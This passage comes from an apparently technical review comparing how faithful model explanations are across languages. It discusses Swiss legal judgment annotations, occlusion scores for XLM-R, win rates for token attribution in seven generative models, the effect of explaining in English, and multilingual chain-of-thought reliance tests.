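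Two law students and a lawyer annotated 108 cases, half of them approvals and half dismissals. Hugging Face's *OcclusionSwissJudgmentPrediction* lists 38 in German, 36 in French and 34 in Italian. The annotators labelled sentences as supporting the judgment, opposing it or neutral. They labelled some sentences in parts because one sentence can contain facts that point in opposite directions.

The annotators read the entire decision, including the court's reasoning, while the models see only the facts. Reading the reasoning makes the labels more consistent, but annotators may label a fact as supporting the judgment only because of how the court later interpreted it. The study could measure agreement only in German, the one language in which all three experts annotated the cases. Their annotations overlapped well, though less for passages that opposed the judgment. The experts then settled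 their differences through discussion.

To explain a model's prediction, the researchers delete one to four sentences with the same expert label and measure how the model's confidence changes. The deleted text counts as supporting the prediction if confidence falls and as opposing it if confidence rises. They compare this result with the expert label and calculate F1 for each label. The final test uses 27 German, 24 French and 23 Italian cases.

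The paper mentions no margin around zero for this procedure, so a passage would count as neutral only if deleting it left the model's confidence exactly the same. This may explain why F1 for neutral passages is never above 19.1%, even though they are the most common kind in every language. As with CoS-E, faithful explanations of wrong predictions also score lower, because the expert labels concern the court's actual decision.

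Long cases also dominate the results. A case with 15 neutral sentences allows 15 deletions of one sentence but 1,365 deletions of four. Four-sentence deletions make up 52% to 61% of the test items in each language.

### Scores by language and training method

The study compares single-language encoders (German-BERT, the French CamemBERT and the Italian UmBERTo) with XLM-R, whose size the paper doesn't state. Most cases are too long for these encoders, so each model reads up to four blocks of 512 tokens, and a small additional transformer combines the results. The training methods come from *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis, 2022). "Joint" means one XLM-R trained on all three languages, and "translated" means training also included machine translations of cases from the other languages.

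The table gives macro F1 for predicting the judgment and F1 for identifying supporting passages, both in percent. The last row is an estimate for deciding by coin flip whether to label each deletion as supporting.

| Model | Prediction, German | Prediction, French | Prediction, Italian | Supporting, German | Supporting, French | Supporting, Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language | 69.1 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 15.1 | 40.2 | 11.2 |
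| XLM-R | 67.9 | 69.2 | 65.3 | 17.5 | 42.8 | 13.5 |
| Single-language, translated | 70.5 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 15.0 |
| XLM-R, translated | 68.9 | 71.1 | 69.9 | 20.8 | 45.8 | 15.4 |
| XLM-R, joint | 68.7 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 27.0 | 48.5 | 18.8 |
| XLM-R, joint, translated | 70.6 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 22.0 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Coin flip | – | – | – | 16.5 | 43.8 | 4.1 |

Supporting passages are easier to identify by chance in French, where they make up 39% of test items, than in German (10%) or Italian (2%). French seems to have by far the best explanations, but four of its six scores are below or within two points of the coin-flip baseline, while every Italian score is well above it. Baumgartner (2022), in *From Occlusion to Transparency*, the thesis behind the annotations, found that Italian did worst and attributed this to its small amount of training data. The coin-flip comparison doesn't support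 that ranking, at least for supporting passages.

Opposing passages make up less than 2% of the test items in every language, too few to show much. F1 for them is between 0.5% and 3.8%, mostly at or below the coin-flip level.

Within each language, XLM-R identifies supporting passages 2.2 to 2.5 points better than the single-language encoder, even though it predicts judgments less well. This doesn't conflict with Zhao and Aletras, who found less faithful explanations on XLM-R, because the Swiss study measures agreement with experts rather than faithfulness. XLM-R's advantage is small enough that another training run might remove it. Niklaus and colleagues trained each model three times, and their prediction scores had standard deviations of up to 2.6 points. Santosh and colleagues report no standard deviations for explanations.

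Joint training brings a larger improvement, raising the score for supporting passages by 9.5 points in German, 5.7 in French and 5.3 in Italian compared with XLM-R trained separately in each language. Adding translations to joint training then improves prediction in all three languages but lowers the explanation score in German and French. The researchers conclude that better prediction doesn't necessarily bring better explanations. Across the six models, prediction and explanation scores correlate at 0.78 in Italian but at about zero in German and French.

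None of these models had to explain cases in a language missing from its fine-tuning data. Niklaus and colleagues did test prediction in such languages. XLM-R's macro F1 fell by about ten points in German and eleven in French, but in Italian it was 2.2 points higher than after training on the few Italian cases alone. Evaluating the explanations of these zero-shot models would test transfer between languages more directly than the published scores do.

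Santosh and colleagues also replaced the name of the lower court in each case with another court's name. The name averages only seven words in a text of about 350 and should not affect the outcome. In Italian, the change turned a predicted approval into a dismissal in 0.1% of cases for the single-language model and 4.9% for the joint XLM-R. The joint model matched the experts' choice of important passages better, but it relied more on the court's name.

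## The same questions in generative language models

Faithfulness also varies between languages in generative models, but the order of the languages changes with the model, the texts and how the test alters the input. The language of the explanation has a more consistent effect. When two models explained non-English texts in English, they cited evidence that mattered less to their predictions.

Most generative models are trained on many languages from the start, so there is rarely a single-language counterpart to compare them with when measuring a faithfulness gap. Unlike XLM-R, they also take instructions as input along with the text, and they can cite evidence for their own answers or write out their reasoning. The figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, because most of the models tested here are older and smaller.

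### Deleting words or replacing them

*ICE* tests whether the top-ranked fifth of the tokens preserves a prediction better than random tokens do. Its score is almost the same as Zhao and Aletras's rescaled sufficiency, so higher is better. The win rate is the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that the explanation beats, where 50% is chance.

In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a probability of 0.72, a score of (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Replacing them instead with tokens from other examples, excluding tokens that would reveal a label, produces "gorgeous a seductive an", with a probability of 0.61, a score of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

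Choosing between deleting words and replacing them can reverse the result. On the inference dataset e-SNLI, attention in Llama 3.2 has a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rises from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a review leaves the text badly broken. Replacement keeps the length but may introduce words that compete with the rationale. The researchers therefore recommend reporting both results and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence.

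Masking is a third option for encoders, since XLM-R saw mask tokens throughout training. GPT-2 did not, and masking lowers attention's win rate on short English reviews from 59.8% to about 13%. These effects may therefore differ in size on XLM-R. But XLM-R's faithfulness gap also depends on the alteration, since it nearly disappears under the soft measures.

### Seven models in six languages

The next experiment used sentiment datasets originally written in six languages. The table gives attention's win rates in percent, with deletion first and replacement second. A dash means the model produced no valid output.

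| Model | French | German | Hindi | Chinese | Turkish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 15.8 / 23.9 | 49.1 / 52.2 | 65.4 / 68.8 | 57.5 / 50.0 | 29.7 / 43.2 | 62.4 / 71.7 |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 59.6 / 65.1 | 48.6 / 51.6 | 62.3 / 66.1 | 52.7 / 58.3 | 73.7 / 65.6 | 69.0 / 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 44.9 / 39.7 | 49.0 / 46.2 | 53.7 / 52.3 | 58.3 / 52.9 | 59.2 / 54.8 | 37.1 / 23.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 62.6 / 62.3 | 82.7 / 70.1 | 50.2 / 51.0 | 60.6 / 56.2 | 79.3 / 81.6 | 57.0 / 48.5 |
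| Mistral (7B) | 53.5 / 51.0 | 65.6 / 55.5 | 53.1 / 51.3 | 60.2 / 50.0 | 57.2 / 53.1 | 72.6 / 62.9 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 67.2 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 12.0 | 65.4 / – | 56.1 / – | 49.0 / 50.7 | – / 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 80.8 / 81.8 | 39.1 / 35.1 | 44.6 / 35.1 | 49.1 / 37.3 | 73.0 / 70.3 | 63.4 / 44.8 |

The win rate depends far more on the combination of model and language than on the language by itself. The lowest and highest win rates, 12.0% and 82.7%, are both in German. With deletion, the six languages' average win rates are between 54% and 60%, but the seven models range from 15.8% to 80.8% in French alone.

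More than a quarter of the results in the table are below 50%, which means that random tokens preserved the prediction better than the explanation did. In English, this happened in 18 of 56 deletion tests, 14 of them with gradients. In some film reviews, gradients in Llama 3.1 ranked "a" highest and ignored the adjectives. Results just below 50% may be due to chance, since the reported margins of error are mostly between two and six points.

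The better attribution method also varies between combinations of model and language. On Mistral in Arabic, attention scores 72.6% and gradients 39.9%, but on LFM2 in French, gradients score 73.4% and attention 59.6%. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Across five prompts for the same English reviews, attention's win rate on GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. XLM-R isn't affected by this because it needs no prompt.

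### Token counts and translated texts

How much the tokenizer splits words doesn't predict these scores. GPT-2 uses 8.1 times as many tokens per character in Hindi as in English, but only 1.8 times as many in French. Yet attention's win rate is 65.4% in Hindi and 15.8% in French.

This contrast is weaker than it looks, and GPT-2's Hindi results are poor evidence against the tokenizer account of XLM-R's gap. In a separate test of rationale length, the paper reports a French win rate of 49.0% for GPT-2 with the same method and length. With that figure, Hindi would still score higher, but French would be close to chance instead of far below it. GPT-2 also learned mostly from English text, and even in English it classifies only 52% to 74% of short reviews correctly, where guessing would get about 50%.

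The control with translated texts is more relevant to XLM-R, because several XLM-R studies also use different texts for each language. The researchers machine-translated 200 English film-review sentences into French and German to give both languages the same content. On the original datasets, GPT-2 scored 15.8% in French and 52.4% in German (49.1% in the main table). On the translations, it scored higher in French (37.6%) than in German (34.1%). A smaller Qwen model scored 36.3% in French and 41.4% in German on the translations.

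The researchers decline to rank languages, but in their appendix they recommend models and methods for each one, based on scores from the original datasets. Those recommendations may not hold for other texts in the same language.

All four translated scores are also below GPT-2's 60.6% on English film reviews from the same dataset. The drop could come from the language or from the translation.

### Asking a model to name its evidence

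Researchers disagree about whether the words a generative model names as its evidence are more faithful than attribution scores. Brandl and Eberle masked words in English texts and found that the predicted probability fell faster when they masked the words models named than when they masked words chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation or input-times-gradient. The attribution methods often gave their highest scores to formatting, such as the start-of-text marker.

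However, the comparison favours the named words. Brandl and Eberle ordered them by searching for those whose masking lowered the probability most, but used each attribution method's own ranking. Masking the named words in random order had a weaker effect.

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion on three classification datasets, finding attributions more faithful than the evidence the models named. It included texts that the models misclassified, whereas Brandl and Eberle explained only correct predictions. It also suggests that low accuracy may have caused the inconclusive results of earlier studies.

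### Explaining in English or in the input language

Banerjee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B machine-translated texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models had to predict a label, copy one to three passages as evidence and write a short explanation. They wrote the explanation either in the language of the text or in English, but always copied the evidence from the original text.

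Comprehensiveness here is the share of predictions that change when a placeholder replaces the evidence. Agreement is token F1 with human evidence. Higher scores are better for both.

| Task | Language | Model | Comprehensiveness, input language | Comprehensiveness, English | Agreement, input language | Agreement, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Hindi | Qwen | 0.719 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.467 |
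| Inference | Hindi | Llama | 0.678 | 0.604 | 0.545 | 0.509 |
| Inference | Bengali | Qwen | 0.488 | 0.419 | 0.375 | 0.507 |
| Inference | Bengali | Llama | 0.445 | 0.401 | 0.267 | 0.472 |
| Hate speech | Hindi | Qwen | 0.616 | 0.567 | 0.354 | 0.290 |
| Hate speech | Hindi | Llama | 0.820 | 0.804 | 0.221 | 0.261 |
| Hate speech | Bengali | Qwen | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.359 | 0.280 |
| Hate speech | Bengali | Llama | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.277 | 0.254 |

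Comprehensiveness is lower with English explanations in all 24 combinations of language, model and task, including a third task, fact-checking. The difference is significant in 19 of them, and most of the exceptions are in Bengali. Accuracy changes by less than one percentage point, so the models still process the texts about equally well.

Agreement with people rises in 12 of the 16 combinations for inference and fact-checking, but in only four of the eight for hate speech. The researchers suggest that English explanations lose slang and other cultural cues. In one Chinese example, the model's Chinese explanation includes a slur as evidence, but its English explanation omits it.

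A Hindi example shows how agreement and comprehensiveness can diverge. The first sentence means "It was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house", and the second means that she used an umbrella because of the rain. Qwen's Hindi explanation cites both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changes its prediction. Its English explanation cites only the rain, and masking that does not change the prediction.

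The first test also hides more words, which makes a change more likely. But longer evidence probably doesn't fully account for the result. Sufficiency, here the share of predictions that stay the same when only the evidence remains, rises in all 24 combinations with English explanations, even though shorter evidence would normally lower it.

The order of the explanation and the evidence doesn't seem to matter either. When the models wrote the explanation first, comprehensiveness changed by at most 0.008. The researchers infer that the instruction to explain in English affects the whole response, including which evidence the models choose.

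The scores can't be compared with those for XLM-R because the generative models select their own evidence, in passages of varying length, and the test counts changed labels instead of measuring a fall in probability. The test also has no random baseline. With three possible labels, a model that picked one at random after every masking would change its label two thirds of the time and keep it one third of the time. Qwen's scores on English inference are close to these rates, at 0.657 for comprehensiveness and 0.312 for sufficiency. Masking random passages of the same length would show whether the evidence matters or the placeholders alone change the model's answers.

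Agreement is also a rough measure for inference, because the human evidence consists of words from a translated explanation that reappear in the text. Only 58% of the explanation's words reappear in Hindi and 52% in Bengali.

The finding about explanation language does not apply to XLM-R because the model does not generate explanations. Attribution methods score its input words, regardless of which language the auditor reads.

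### Written reasoning, language and model size

Reasoning models write out steps before answering, and researchers can test whether the answer depends on those steps by putting a mistake in them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning on school maths problems in 11 languages. The table shows how often four sizes of one model family gave the altered number as the answer.

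| Parameters | English | Average of the other ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 7B | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 14B | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 32B | 0.12 | 0.53 |

As model size increases from 7 to 32 billion parameters, reliance on the last reasoning step falls sharply in English but hardly at all in the other languages. Two sizes of a Llama-based model show a weaker version of this pattern. Ignoring a planted error may also be a good sign if the model has already worked out the right answer. These results are a reason not to assume that a size effect found on English encoders applies in other languages, though they don't measure attribution quality.

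Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, suggest that models rely on their reasoning more often when they can't recall the answer. The researchers replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite in eight languages, using four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On knowledge questions, this lowered the probability of the original answer by more than about 1% in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba cases. On mostly mathematical questions, average reliance showed no such trend.

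The Yoruba figure is uncertain because the models produced valid reasoning and answers for only 35% of the questions, compared with 97% in English. The program that inserted the mistakes also changed multiple words more often in some languages with less training text. A test that replaced all the reasoning with dots avoids this second problem and gave the most robust difference between the two kinds of question.

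Written steps and attributions can also conflict. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, tested Gemma 3 on questions that required combining two documents. For Chinese questions with at least one document in another language, the model failed the sub-question about the first document in 33% of the cases where its final answer was right. In similar cases with English questions, an attribution method that erases words still gave the first document at least a third of the total importance. The model apparently used the document without being able to answer the sub-question about it.

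Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, come closest to a comparison with single-language models. They tested Llama 3.1 and versions of Llama adapted to French and Greek on maths problems, some of them unsolvable. They measured faithfulness as how often a model's written verdict on solvability matched a prediction made from its internal vectors. The adapted model scored higher than the general one in Greek (0.510 against 0.498) but lower in French (0.498 against 0.529), so adaptation did not consistently improve faithfulness. However, the adapted models still know other languages, and the French one solved only half as many French problems as the general model.
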